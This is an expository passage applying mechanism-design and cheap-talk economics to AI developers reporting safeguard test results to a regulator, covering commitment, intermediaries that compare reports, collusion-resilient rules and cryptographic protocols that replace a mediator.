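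Suppose two developers can test whether a shared type of safeguard works, and the regulator's decision applies to both. If both want approval, the rule that lets through a third of unsafe cases remains stable, because adding information to it could only reduce their chance of approval. The second developer therefore makes no difference.

Now suppose the second developer has already fixed the weakness and wants the regulator to refuse. After each recommendation to approve, it can run a follow-up test that lowers the probability of safety from 0.75 to 0.74 in 96% of cases and proves the safeguard sound in the other 4%. The regulator refuses at 0.74, so the approval rate falls from 67% to under 3%. The first developer can respond with a test that raises some of the doubtful cases back to 0.75. As long as any doubt remains, one of the two developers gains by testing further, so only full disclosure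 is stable.

Competition can also suppress information. Suppose each developer has tested only its rival's model, and can either publish a result that settles whether that model is safe or publish nothing. A developer gains 1 from its own model's approval and loses 0.2 from its rival's. If both publish, each model has a 1/2 chance of approval and each developer earns 0.4 on average, so colluding developers would publish. When they act separately, publishing can only help the rival, so neither publishes and the regulator refuses both models. The condition on tests fails because neither developer can supply the missing information about its own model.

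When developers test their own models, how much they disclose depends largely on whether approvals are scarce. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyses similar senders who compete to be chosen by one receiver by disclosing the quality of their own proposals. Each sender discloses more as the number of competitors grows, approaching full disclosure in the limit. This result would apply to a government agency choosing one model to buy. If a regulator can approve every model, developers don't have to compete in this way, and each can keep using the disclosure rule that suits it best, provided the models' safety is unrelated.

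### Promises that may not hold

Real commitments are often incomplete. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study rules that the sender may be able to override. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, use a simpler model with two states and two actions. The sender announces a rule, which determines the message with probability ρ. Otherwise, the sender sees the state and chooses any message it likes. The receiver knows ρ but cannot tell whether a given message came from the rule.

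In the approval example, a developer that can override its rule always claims its model is safe. Unsafe models therefore receive a recommendation to approve with probability at least 1 − ρ. The regulator follows the recommendation only if no more than a third of unsafe models receive it, so ρ must be at least 2/3.

Above that level, the developer can make up for the overrides by announcing a stricter rule. When ρ is 0.8, it promises to let through one unsafe model in six instead of one in three. With the overrides, a third of unsafe models still get through, and the approval rate stays at 2/3. When ρ is 0.6, even a promise to let through no unsafe models is not enough. A model recommended for approval is safe with a probability of only 0.71, so the regulator refuses everything. A small loss of credibility can therefore have no effect or end communication entirely. In this example only the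 developer loses, because the regulator's average payoff is 0 either way.

Lin and Liu (2024) consider a sender whose messages outsiders can check only by their overall frequency. Suppose an auditor sees that a developer recommended approval for 200 of its 300 models, as its rule requires, but does not know which models were safe. The auditor would notice if the developer recommended approval for all 300, but not if it swapped a safe model for an unsafe one, because the total would still be 200. The developer gains nothing from the swap, however, if every approval is worth the same to it. More generally, Corrao and Dai note that when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, it can credibly follow the same disclosure rules under this check as under full commitment.

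The result may not hold if approvals differ in value. If unsafe models sell better, perhaps because strong safeguards also block some harmless requests, an approval might be worth 1.5 for an unsafe model and 1 for a safe one. Each swap would then earn the developer 0.5 without changing the total. If lawsuits made unsafe models less profitable than safe ones, the developer would have no reason to swap. Checking frequencies also requires many cases, and a developer may release only a few major models a year. An intermediary that handles reports from several companies would build a record sooner.

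Full commitment has a drawback for a regulator that relies on unverified reports. Iakovlev (2026) notes in *Adversarial Elicitation* that a developer facing a completely fixed response can always send uninformative reports, so the regulator can guarantee itself no more than it would get without communication. Keeping some discretion can help. In one of Iakovlev's examples, the decision is a number between 0 and 1, which could represent a level of access. Half the time, a fixed rule gives full access after a report of "strong" and none after "weak". The rest of the time, the regulator decides for itself.

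A developer will use both reports only if they are equally attractive. The fixed rule favours "strong" by the widest possible margin, so the regulator's own decisions must favour "weak" by the same margin. This is possible only if developers with strong safeguards always report "weak" and the others always report "strong". The regulator can then infer each developer's safeguards by reversing its report, but the fixed rule gives the wrong access in the half of cases it decides. A useful scheme must balance what the regulator learns against these errors. The analysis does not consider equilibria in which every developer sends the same report, although no scheme of this type can rule them out.

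### A laboratory test

Fréchette and colleagues tested their model on 384 New York University undergraduates. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first announced a plan giving the probability of each message for each colour, then saw the ball and could secretly revise the plan. The message followed the announced plan rather than the revised one with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. Senders could lie about the colour in half of the groups, while those in the other half could only tell the truth or send a blank message.

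Each student played 25 paid rounds in a fixed role, with a new random partner each round. The analysis uses the last ten rounds. Fréchette and colleagues measured the information in the messages by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. A correlation of 1 means the messages reveal the colour, and 0 means they are useless.

| | Plan binds 20% of the time | 80% | 100% |
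|---|---|---|---|
| Lies possible: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lies possible: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Lies impossible: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Lies impossible: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

As the theory predicts, commitment made senders' messages more informative when they could lie and less informative when they could not. The reduction occurs because a sender with a binding plan can stay silent about good news as well as bad, so receivers can no longer infer bad news from silence.

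Senders also broke their promises when they could. In the group where senders could lie and the plan bound them 80% of the time, the correlation was 0.43 for the announced plans and 0.02 for the revised plans. Most of the drop came from senders who had promised to admit when the ball was blue, then saw a blue ball and said it was red. Receivers seemed to expect this. They paid little attention to announced plans that bound senders only 20% of the time, and much more to plans that always bound them.

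The largest departure from the theory came with full commitment. A sender should then achieve the same result whether or not it can lie, but the correlation was 0.34 when senders could lie and 0.77 when they could not. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who behaved as if they had no commitment, claiming red every time if they could lie and revealing the colour if they could not. The senders were students playing for $2 a round, and they may have overlooked an advantage that a company's lawyers would find. Still, the result gives a regulator a reason to make false reports difficult even when developers have promised to follow a rule.

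The receivers became gradually more willing to guess red as the evidence grew stronger, rather than switching sharply from blue to red at the point where the theory says they should. With such receivers, a sender earned most by being more honest than the theory recommends, because a message just strong enough to persuade in theory often fails. A developer facing a similarly hesitant regulator might let through one unsafe model in four instead of one in three. The probability of safety after a recommendation to approve would then be 0.8, and the regulator's average payoff from following it would rise from 0 to 1/8.

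## Two developers who know the same facts

An intermediary that relies on one developer's reports achieves nothing if that developer always wants approval. A second developer that knows the same facts changes this, because the intermediary can compare the two developers' reports. Arieli and colleagues work out exactly which policies an intermediary can then produce.

The state is a fact that both developers know for certain, such as whether a type of safeguard they both use can withstand attack. The regulator makes one decision, to approve or refuse, for both developers. The intermediary's rule is a table with a row for each report developer A can make and a column for each report B can make. Each cell gives the probability that the intermediary recommends approval.

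### Answering conflicting reports with refusal

Suppose that in the approval example both developers want approval whether the safeguard is safe or unsafe. The intermediary can use this table:

| | B reports "safe" | B reports "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| A reports "safe" | x | 0 |
| A reports "unsafe" | 0 | y |

If both developers are honest, the intermediary recommends approval with probability x when the safeguard is safe and probability y when it is unsafe. If one of them lies, their reports conflict and the intermediary recommends refusal. Refusal hurts both developers, so neither can gain by lying alone, whatever x and y are. This holds even though the intermediary cannot tell which of them lied.

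Truthful reporting therefore rules out no policy, and only obedience limits the intermediary. Arieli and colleagues show that when the regulator has two possible decisions, obedience requires only that following the advice give the regulator at least as high an average payoff as the best decision it could make without advice. This is enough because if the regulator could gain by approving after a recommendation to refuse, approving every time would give it a higher average payoff than following the advice. In the example, following the advice gives an average payoff of (x − 3y)/2 and refusing everything gives 0, so y can be at most a third of x.

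The full-information policy (x = 1, y = 0) and the policy a developer would choose under full commitment (x = 1, y = 1/3) both meet this condition. A single developer's reports could not support either policy. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* shows that with one sender and two actions, a mediator helps neither the sender nor the receiver, although it can help a third party affected by the decision.

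The choice of y determines who benefits from the second developer. At y = 0, the regulator gets its full-information payoff. At y = 1/3, the developers get all the benefit, as they would under full commitment. It therefore matters a lot to the regulator who writes the intermediary's rule.

It also matters that the regulator does not see the reports. A regulator with a prior of 0.8 might well approve after seeing conflicting reports, so developers would have less to fear from contradicting each other. With an intermediary, the regulator receives only a recommendation to refuse. If the developers are honest and x is 1, it receives that recommendation only when the safeguard is unsafe, so it follows the advice.

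### The general condition

Theorem 1 in Arieli and colleagues' paper covers any number of states and any combination of developers' interests. If one developer strictly prefers approval in state s and the other strictly prefers refusal in state t, the policy must make approval at least as likely in s as in t. A policy passes the truthful-reporting test if and only if it meets this condition for every pair of states.

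By the revelation principle, the proof only needs to consider tables of reports in which each developer names a state and is honest in equilibrium. The cells where both developers name the same state then contain the policy, and p(s) denotes the policy's approval probability in state s.

Suppose A wants approval in s and B wants refusal in t, and look at the cell where A reports t and B reports s. A single lie can lead to this cell in two ways:

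- The state is s and A has lied. To stop A from gaining, the probability in the cell must be no higher than p(s).
- The state is t and B has lied. B wants refusal, so to stop B from gaining, the probability must be no lower than p(t).

No number can satisfy both limits unless p(s) is at least p(t), so the condition is necessary.

It is also sufficient. Each cell with conflicting reports has only these two limits, and they don't depend on what is in the other conflicting cells. The intermediary can therefore fill the cells one at a time. For the cell where A reports t and B reports s, it can do the following:

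| What A wants in s | What B wants in t | Probability of recommending approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approval | 0 |
| Refusal | Refusal | 1 |
| Approval | Refusal | Halfway between p(s) and p(t) |
| Refusal | Approval | Halfway between p(s) and p(t) |

When the developers want opposite things, the theorem's condition guarantees that the halfway value lies within both limits. An indifferent developer sets no limit.

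The reporting condition depends on neither the prior nor how strongly a developer prefers one decision, although obedience does depend on the prior. A developer with a billion dollars at stake is no harder to keep honest than one with a thousand, because lying when the other developer tells the truth never makes its preferred decision more likely.

If no developer is ever indifferent, the theorem sorts the states into four classes.

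| Who wants approval | What the policy must do |
|---|---|
| Both developers | Approve at least as often as in any state outside this class |
| Neither developer | Approve no more often than in any state outside this class |
| Only A | Approve equally often in every state in this class |
| Only B | Approve equally often in every state in this class |

To derive the rule for states where neither developer wants approval, let t be such a state and s any state where at least one developer wants approval. The other developer wants refusal in t, so p(s) must be at least p(t). This inequality is reversed in the preprint but correct in the published version, *Mediated Cheap Talk Design* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023). The same argument in reverse gives the rule for states where both want approval.

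Suppose that in both s and t, A wants approval and B wants refusal. Because A wants approval in s and B wants refusal in t, p(s) must be at least p(t). Swapping the states shows that p(t) must be at least p(s), so the two are equal. The theorem does not order p(s) and p(t) when only A wants approval in one state and only B wants it in the other.

Suppose A always wants approval and B always wants refusal, perhaps because B has its own fix and would gain from a ban on the old safeguard. Then only A wants approval in any state, so the policy must be the same in every state. With a prior of 1/2, the regulator refuses everything. The intermediary will notice if the reports conflict, but either recommendation would reward one of the developers.

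Opposed developers were much more useful under commitment, where their rivalry led to full disclosure, because they could run genuine tests there and can only make claims here. Krishna and Morgan's opposed experts could also reveal something, but they were advising on a matter of degree, and each expert's preferred choice depended on the facts.

When two developers' interests conflict in only some cases, the intermediary can learn part of what they know. Suppose a safeguard has no weakness, a minor one or a severe one. A always wants approval. B, which has the fix, wants approval if there is no weakness and refusal if there is any. The regulator wants refusal only if the weakness is severe. The intermediary can find out whether a weakness exists and act on that, but it must treat minor and severe weaknesses alike.

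### Comparing the intermediary with full commitment

Arieli and colleagues give an example with six equally likely states in which the two developers always agree with each other but often disagree with the regulator. Here, "approve" and "refuse" stand for the example's two actions. Each developer gets 1 from the decision it prefers, and the regulator gets the amount in the table from the decision it prefers. Each party gets 0 from the decision it likes less.

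| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers want | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Regulator wants | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Regulator's payoff if it gets this | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 |

With no information, the regulator refuses everything and gets an average payoff of 1. The developers would most like it to approve in states 2, 3 and 4 only, but following that advice would give it an average payoff of only 1/2. The developers therefore have to accept the regulator's preferred decision in some of the states where the two sides disagree.

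The developers lose least by giving way in the states where the regulator gains most, so the best order is state 4, then 6, 3 and 5. Under full commitment, they go down this list until the regulator earns 1, giving way always in state 4 and 45% of the time in state 6.

An intermediary relying on reports cannot produce that policy, because it would have to meet two incompatible requirements when A reports state 6 and B reports state 4. If the state is really 4, A wants approval and never gets it by being honest, so the intermediary must never recommend approval after these reports to stop A from lying. If the state is really 6, B wants refusal but gets approval 45% of the time by being honest, so the intermediary must recommend approval at least 45% of the time after the same reports to stop B from lying.

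The best working policy for the developers always gives way in state 4 and does so 9/19 of the time in state 3. The table compares it with the alternatives. Arieli and colleagues give the developers' payoffs in the first three rows, and the other figures follow from the same numbers.

| Arrangement | States where the regulator approves | Developers' average payoff | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
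| One developer, cheap talk | None | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two developers and an intermediary, best for developers | 2 always, 3 with probability 10/19 | 43/57, about 0.754 | 1 |
| Full commitment | 2 and 3 always, 6 with probability 0.45 | 91/120, about 0.758 | 1 |
| Two developers and an intermediary, best for the regulator | 2 | 2/3 | 7/6 |
| Full information | 2, 5 and 6 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

Having a second developer gives the developers about 98% of what they would gain from commitment. How large the shortfall can be in other cases is an open question.

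Arieli and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for finding the policy that is best for the developers. When the developers share the same interests, the theorem requires a threshold, α, such that the probability of approval is at least α wherever they want approval and at most α wherever they don't. For a given α, the algorithm goes down the list of disagreements as before, but keeps each approval probability on the required side of α. It has to try only a limited number of values of α, because the developers' payoff changes linearly between them. In the example, the values to try are 0, 1/2 and 1, which give the developers payoffs of 0.754, 0.75 and 0.667.

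With n states, the running time grows in proportion to n log n, the time needed to sort the list. A similar search finds the best policy for one developer when the two have different interests.

The best policy for the regulator is simpler, at least when no developer is ever indifferent, and it never needs a lottery. In any state where all three parties want the same decision, the intermediary recommends that decision. In all other states, it follows one of four rules: recommend refusal, recommend approval, recommend what A wants, or recommend what B wants. The designer only has to work out which of the four is best for the regulator.

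In the six-state example, the best choice is to recommend refusal whenever the parties are not unanimous. The same rule produces the full-information policy in the original approval example, as it does whenever both developers always want approval, because the parties are then unanimous exactly when the regulator wants to approve.

### When both developers lie

The theorem guarantees only that nobody gains by lying alone. In the approval example, this is weak protection. Under the full-information table, a developer with an unsafe safeguard gets nothing whether it is honest or lies alone, so it has no reason to prefer the truth. If it thinks there is any chance that the other developer will say "safe", it does better to say "safe" too.

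If both developers say "safe" in every case, the intermediary always recommends approval. Neither developer wants to change its report, because that would lead to refusal. Joint lying is therefore also an equilibrium of the reporting game as long as the regulator follows the advice, and both developers prefer it to honesty. A regulator that expected joint lying would ignore the advice and refuse everything.

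The intermediary can give developers a positive reason to be honest by recommending approval with probability y when both admit the safeguard is unsafe. Setting y = 0.05 lowers the regulator's average payoff only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.425. But the incentive is weak. Let r be the probability that the other developer lies about an unsafe safeguard. A developer who lies then gets approval with probability r, and one who is honest gets it with probability y(1 − r). Honesty is better for the developer only if r is below y/(1 + y), which is about 5% here. Even at y = 1/3, where the regulator gains nothing from the advice, r must be below 25%.

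Redesigning the table would not remove the bad equilibrium. Developers that always want approval have the same payoffs whether the safeguard is safe or unsafe, so any pair of reports that is an equilibrium in the safe state is also an equilibrium in the unsafe state. Adding a third permitted message removed the lying equilibrium in Whitmeyer's example, but it can't do so here because the developers would still face the same game in both states. Removing the equilibrium would require something outside the table that makes their payoffs differ between the states, such as a chance that someone later discovers the failure and penalises them.

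With the full-information table, the regulator can tolerate some risk of joint lying. Suppose it thinks there is a probability λ that developers with an unsafe safeguard will lie together. After a recommendation to approve, the probability of safety is then 1/(1 + λ), which is at least 3/4 if λ is no more than 1/3. With the table that is best for the developers, that probability is already exactly 3/4 without any joint lying, so any risk of it makes the regulator reject the advice.

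### Collusion and larger groups

Developers might come to lie together without discussing it, but they could also explicitly agree to do so. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Resilient Information Aggregation*, look for rules that withstand such agreements. They call a rule k-resilient if no group of up to k senders can lie together in a way that benefits every member. With two developers that always want approval, a 2-resilient rule must approve equally often in every state, just as it would with a single developer, because the pair could otherwise report whichever state leads to approval most often.

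If three or more developers all know the state, the intermediary can base its advice on the state that most of them report. No developer can change the outcome alone, so honesty is an equilibrium for every policy that the regulator is willing to obey, whatever the developers want. The intermediary can therefore implement the full-information policy even when some developers always want approval and others always want refusal. The majority rule also withstands collusion by any group of fewer than half the developers.

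But honesty is again only weakly optimal under majority rule. If everyone else says "safe", one developer's report can't change the outcome, so everyone saying "safe" is also an equilibrium.

If groups of half or more can collude, what the developers want matters again. Adapted to regulation, an example from Arieli and colleagues has four developers, any two of whom may collude. Developers 1, 2 and 3 want approval when a safeguard is safe, and developers 2, 3 and 4 want refusal when it is unsafe. If 1 and 2 report "unsafe" while 3 and 4 report "safe", the intermediary cannot tell which pair is lying. To deter 1 and 2 from lying about a safe safeguard, it must respond to these reports by recommending approval no more often than the policy does when the safeguard is safe. To deter 3 and 4 from lying about an unsafe one, it must recommend approval at least as often as the policy does when the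 safeguard is unsafe.

The policy must therefore make approval at least as likely in the safe state as in the unsafe one. The developers' interests impose no other restriction. The intermediary can follow any report on which at least three developers agree. If they divide two against two, it can set the probability of approval halfway between those for the two reports.

If all the developers always want approval, the intermediary can guard better against collusion by recommending refusal unless the reports are unanimous. Collusion then succeeds only if every developer takes part. But a single developer can also block approval for everyone, by mistake or because it wants its competitors' models refused. Majority rule withstands a few such developers but fails if most developers collude. The better rule depends on whether collusion or wrongful blocking is the greater danger.

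Neither rule works if one company can submit several reports under different names. Arieli and colleagues mention this problem for online platforms, where false identities are easy to create. An intermediary for AI developers would be able to check identities more easily, but it should still ask whether two developers share an owner or rely on the same outside tester.

A developer might also help another to lie in return for money or under threat, without benefiting directly from the lie. *Resilient Information Aggregation* covers this with a stronger condition, under which no group can lie in a way that benefits even one of its members. For both conditions, the paper gives an efficient method of finding the best rule, even though the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of developers.

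### Developers that may be mistaken

The full-information rule in the approval example fails if the developers' test results contain even small errors. Suppose each developer's tests are right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. If A's tests indicate that the safeguard is unsafe, B's tests indicate the opposite with probability 0.095. Under the full-information table, A gets nothing if it reports the bad result. If it claims that the safeguard is safe, it gets approval with probability 0.095, so A does better by lying.

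To make honest reporting worthwhile for the developers, the intermediary must recommend approval with some probability y when both report "unsafe". A developer with an "unsafe" result then gets approval with probability 0.905y by reporting it honestly and 0.095 by lying, so y must be at least about 0.105. This reduces the regulator's average payoff to about 0.31, compared with 0.45 if the developers reported honestly without this incentive. If the tests are right 90% of the time, the payoff falls to 0.12. If they are right less than about 86% of the time, the intermediary is useless, and the regulator does best to refuse everything.

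Majority rule has the same problem. Suppose one of three developers gets a bad result and the other two report honestly. If the first developer reports "safe", either the outcome stays the same or the majority changes to "safe" and the intermediary recommends approval. The lie cannot hurt the developer and may help it. The result that almost any policy is possible with three developers therefore depends on all of them knowing the state for certain.

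*Resilient Information Aggregation* extends its method to senders with partial and differing information, as long as what each sender wants does not depend on which coalition it joins. The paper gives an example where this condition fails, restated here with five developers. Each developer has a test result of "safe" or "unsafe" and wants the regulator to do what most of the five results support. Three results are "safe" and two are "unsafe". A developer with a "safe" result will want approval if it shares information with the other two that have "safe" results, but refusal if it shares with the two that have "unsafe" results, because most of the results it can then see are "unsafe". Developers that want approval regardless of the results always meet the condition.

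### More than two possible decisions

Besides approving or refusing outright, a regulator may be able to allow a limited release. Arieli and colleagues leave open the general case with more than two decisions. When there are only two, all that matters is whether a developer wants approval to be more or less likely, so one number in each cell is enough. With three, each cell must contain a lottery over three outcomes, and developers may rank these lotteries in many ways.

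The problem is easy to solve when both developers regard a complete ban as the worst outcome in every state. The intermediary can then recommend a ban whenever their reports conflict. Neither developer gains by lying alone, so every policy passes the reporting test, however many decisions are possible. In Ambrus and Takahashi's model, a decision that punished both experts could also keep them honest. The intermediary makes the threat easier to carry out, because the regulator cannot tell whether a recommended ban is a response to conflicting reports or to the facts. But this works only if the policy sometimes calls for a ban. If it never does, the regulator will know that a recommended ban means the reports conflicted, and may ignore it.

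The same method fails if one developer would welcome a ban, for instance because it has no competing product on the market. It also becomes harmful if developers make honest mistakes, since a small disagreement about the facts would trigger the harshest decision.

### Replacing the intermediary with a protocol

The developers and the regulator may not trust any third party with their reports. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) shows when the parties can do without one by exchanging messages under a fixed protocol. It mentions, as one use, rival companies that want to compute joint statistics from their private databases.

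The basic tool is secret sharing. Suppose A reports 1 for "safe" or 0 for "unsafe". It chooses a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and gives each party the line's height at a different point. One point reveals nothing, because a line through it can cross the axis anywhere, but two points are enough to draw the line. (The real scheme does this with a finite set of numbers.) B does the same with its report. Each party then adds the two heights it has received, which gives it a point on a new line that crosses the axis at the sum of the two reports. The parties can therefore calculate with reports that only their senders have seen. Longer calculations of this kind can carry out the intermediary's whole rule, including any lottery, and reveal only the recommendation.

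A selfish party might wait until it has received everyone else's shares of the answer and then withhold its own. Abraham and colleagues prevent this by repeating the final exchange. Most rounds produce a dummy result, and nobody knows in advance which round is real. If a party withholds its share, the others stop for good. It has probably done so in a dummy round, in which case it never learns the answer.

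Two developers and a regulator make three parties. If only one of them might cheat, they can replace the intermediary in either of two ways:

- They can use private channels if there is a *punishment strategy*, a response by the others that leaves a cheat worse off than if it had followed the protocol.
- They can use cryptography without a punishment strategy if they accept a small error, meaning that a party might still gain slightly by cheating.

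In the approval example, the regulator can punish a developer by refusing approval, and the developers can punish the regulator by telling it nothing. Whether these punishments work depends on y. At y = 0, a developer with an unsafe safeguard already expects refusal, so refusal is no added punishment. At y = 1/3, the advice doesn't benefit the regulator, so it loses nothing if the developers stop talking. At a value in between, such as 1/6, both punishments work.

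With a third developer there are four parties, and private channels are enough even without a punishment strategy. The protocol then does not depend on the parties' payoffs, which helps when nobody knows how much an approval is worth to each company.

*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) proves that these requirements cannot be relaxed in general. For some three-party games, private channels without a punishment strategy cannot replace the intermediary. No protocol with a fixed maximum number of rounds works for all three-party games, because the threat to stop eventually no longer deters cheating.

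The requirements are stricter if one party may want to sabotage the process rather than profit from it. If one party may be selfish and another malicious, six parties with a punishment strategy can manage over private channels. Five cannot always do so, even approximately, unless they also have cryptography or a reliable way to broadcast to everyone.

A protocol can achieve only what an honest intermediary could. It calculates the recommendation from whatever the developers enter, so they can still lie together. It also requires trust in, for example, the privacy of the channels and, in some cases, a system for verifying the parties' encryption keys. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also consider the objection that three negotiating companies could just hire an auditing firm. They answer that groups on the internet form and change too quickly for their members to find a firm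 they all trust.

That answer is less convincing for a few large AI developers that deal with the same regulator for years. They have time to choose an auditor, who can ask follow-up questions about a test, which a fixed protocol doesn't allow. A protocol would be most useful for running a lottery that nobody can rig, or for combining results that developers refuse to show to any outsider.

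## Developers who each know only their own results

Comparing developers' reports deters lying only when the developers know the same fact, so it fails when each has tested only its own model.

Suppose developers A and B each have a model that is safe with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The intermediary can let B's report influence its advice about A's model, but the odds of what B will report are the same whether A's model is safe or unsafe. A will send whichever report gives it the best chance of a recommendation to approve, and that chance is the same in both cases. The regulator therefore learns nothing about A's model from the recommendation and refuses to approve it, however many other developers report.

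Dai and Merotto also study firms whose private information is unrelated, but their intermediary can reward honest firms with information about their competitors, which the firms use to set prices. A developer that is only waiting for a decision has no use for such information.

### Why useful advice invites lying

Corrao and Dai give an exact condition for honesty when a developer's payoff depends only on the regulator's decision. After each message from the intermediary, let μ be the regulator's posterior probability that the model is safe, and let v be the developer's payoff from the decision that follows. The developer will report honestly only if μ and v have zero covariance:

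E[vμ] − E[v]E[μ] = 0.

The condition follows from Bayes' rule. If the prior probability that a model is safe is p, a message that leads to posterior μ is μ/p times as common for safe models as for all models. A developer that reports "safe" therefore expects a payoff of E[vμ]/p, which exceeds the average payoff by the covariance divided by p. If the covariance is positive, developers with unsafe models will also report "safe", and if it is negative, developers with safe models will report "unsafe".

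In the approval example, under the developer's best rule with full commitment, the posterior is 3/4 and the payoff is 1 with probability 2/3, and both are zero otherwise. The covariance between the posterior and the payoff is 2/3 × 3/4 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing by the prior of 1/2 gives 1/3, which is the difference between a safe developer's approval rate of 1 and the average approval rate of 2/3.

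No useful rule can avoid this gap when the regulator can only approve or refuse, or when decisions are graded but more confidence in safety never hurts the developer. In both cases, the message with the higher posterior in any pair gives the developer at least as high a payoff, so the differences in posterior and payoff never have opposite signs. The product of these differences, averaged over random pairs of messages, is twice the covariance between posterior and payoff. The covariance can therefore be zero only if every pair of messages has the same posterior or the same payoff, in which case the intermediary achieves nothing that cheap talk could not.

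Corrao and Dai show that their results still hold if the developer gains more from approval in one state than in another, provided it ranks the possible decisions, and all lotteries over them, in the same order in every state. For example, if the regulator can only approve or refuse, a fine that reduces but does not eliminate the profit from releasing an unsafe model leaves the problem unchanged.

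Publicly committing to a test does not help either if the developer sees the outcome in private. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, find that a sender who cares only about the decision can then achieve exactly what it could by cheap talk. They also show, in a model with two states, that if the sender ranks the decisions in the same order in both states, its messages can be informative, for some priors, only if that order differs from the receiver's order in each state.

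A developer fails this test if it prefers full release to limited release and limited release to a ban, because the regulator ranks the three decisions in the same order when the model is safe. Another developer might like limited release best, perhaps because full release would expose it to lawsuits, and like a ban least. That developer passes because the regulator never ranks the decisions that way, whether it believes the model is safe or unsafe.

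### When more confidence can hurt

As in Corrao and Dai's laptop example, an intermediary needs some message that the developer would rather it did not send. Applying that example's numbers to a developer offering a system to three public agencies shows how often the intermediary must send that message. The system has either strict or light safeguards, and only the developer knows which. Two agencies do cyber-defence work and need light safeguards, because a strict system refuses too many questions about attacks. The third runs a public helpline and needs strict safeguards. An unsuitable system is worth nothing to an agency, and adopting any system costs a third of what a suitable one is worth. Each agency therefore adopts if the probability that the system suits it is at least 1/3.

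The developer wants as many agencies as possible to adopt. All three agencies put the prior probability of strict safeguards at 1/6, and all hear the same message. If the probability stays below 1/3 after the message, the two cyber-defence agencies adopt. If it rises to between 1/3 and 2/3, all three adopt. If it rises above 2/3, only the helpline adopts.

With cheap talk, every message the developer uses must lead to the same number of adoptions, because the developer would drop any message that led to fewer. The agencies' posteriors average 1/6, so at least one message must leave the probability at or below 1/6, where two agencies adopt. The developer's payoff is therefore 2. If the intermediary could verify the facts, it could lead the agencies to a posterior of 0 half the time and 1/3 the other half, for an average of 2.5 adoptions.

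An intermediary that relies on the developer's report has to add an unfavourable message, which reveals that the safeguards are strict and leaves only one adopter. Let f be the frequency of the favourable message, with posterior 1/3, and u the frequency of the unfavourable one, with posterior 1. Compared with the usual two adoptions, the favourable message gains the developer one and the unfavourable message loses it one. The covariance is zero when

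f(1/3 − 1/6) = u(1 − 1/6), so f = 5u.

The posteriors must also average 1/6, so f/3 + u = 1/6. The two conditions give u = 1/16 and f = 5/16, and the message with posterior 0 has the remaining probability of 5/8.

| Probability of strict safeguards after the message | Agencies that adopt | Frequency with an unverified report | Frequency with verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 5/16 | 1/2 |
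| 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Average adoptions | | 2.25 | 2.5 |

The unfavourable message makes the favourable one credible. Only a developer that reports strict safeguards risks losing both cyber-defence agencies, and this risk offsets its better chance of winning all three. One unfavourable message can support five favourable ones because its posterior lies five times as far from the prior, so it does five times as much to reduce the covariance. The intermediary therefore keeps the favourable posterior as close to the prior as it can and the unfavourable one as far away as possible.

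The order of the two posteriors is essential. Corrao and Dai show that, except at exceptional priors, an intermediary improves on cheap talk only if some change in belief raises the developer's payoff above the cheap-talk level and a further change in the same direction lowers it below that level. If the prior probability of strict safeguards were above 2/3, only the helpline would adopt under cheap talk. Moving belief towards light safeguards would raise adoptions to three and then lower them to two, which is still more than one. No message would be bad enough to make the favourable one credible, so the intermediary could not improve on cheap talk.

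An intermediary that controls more than information can create the bad outcome itself. In an extension where the mediator also sets the price, Corrao and Dai find that the mediator can help even at these high priors. A very low price after some messages costs the seller enough to support better terms after others. An intermediary between developers and a regulator could use conditions on a release in the same way.

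The agencies can also gain from the intermediary. If a suitable system is worth 1, their combined average benefit is 1 when they hear nothing and 13/12 with the intermediary in the table. With verification it falls back to 1, because the developer's preferred rule then never reveals that the safeguards are strict. At priors below 1/6, the agencies do better with the intermediary than in any cheap-talk equilibrium.

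A developer can sign up before or after it runs its tests. An honest rule gives it the same average payoff whatever its results, so the results give it no reason to join or stay away. Corrao and Dai cite a proof that the developer's best payoff is the same whether it chooses the intermediary before or after learning the facts.

### Why the gap to verification never closes

The intermediary in the example gains half of what verification would add. It could not gain the full amount in any example of this kind. Corrao and Dai prove this for a single sender that ranks decisions, and lotteries over them, in the same order in every state. With such a sender, mediation achieves less than verification whenever verification improves on cheap talk.

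The proof slightly changes the frequencies, making each message more common if it brings more adoptions than average and less common if it brings fewer, in proportion to the difference. In the table, where the average is 2.25 adoptions, one such change raises the frequency of the favourable message from 31% to 43% and lowers the other two from 62.5% to 55% and from 6% to 2%. Average adoptions rise to about 2.41. The average posterior is still 1/6, because payoffs and posteriors were uncorrelated before the change. An intermediary that could check the facts could therefore use the new frequencies, but one that relies on reports could not, because payoffs and posteriors now have a positive covariance.

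This improvement is available whenever the developer values some messages more than others. If it values them all equally, it could have sent them itself by cheap talk. A mediated rule can therefore match verification only where no intermediary was needed.

Corrao and Dai also apply their theory to a lobbyist and a policymaker, an example closer to licensing than the laptop one. The policymaker can keep the status quo or choose one of several new policies, each suited to a different state. The lobbyist always prefers a higher-numbered policy and likes the status quo least. If the lobbyist is a developer, the policies might be licences for increasingly broad uses, with no licence as the status quo.

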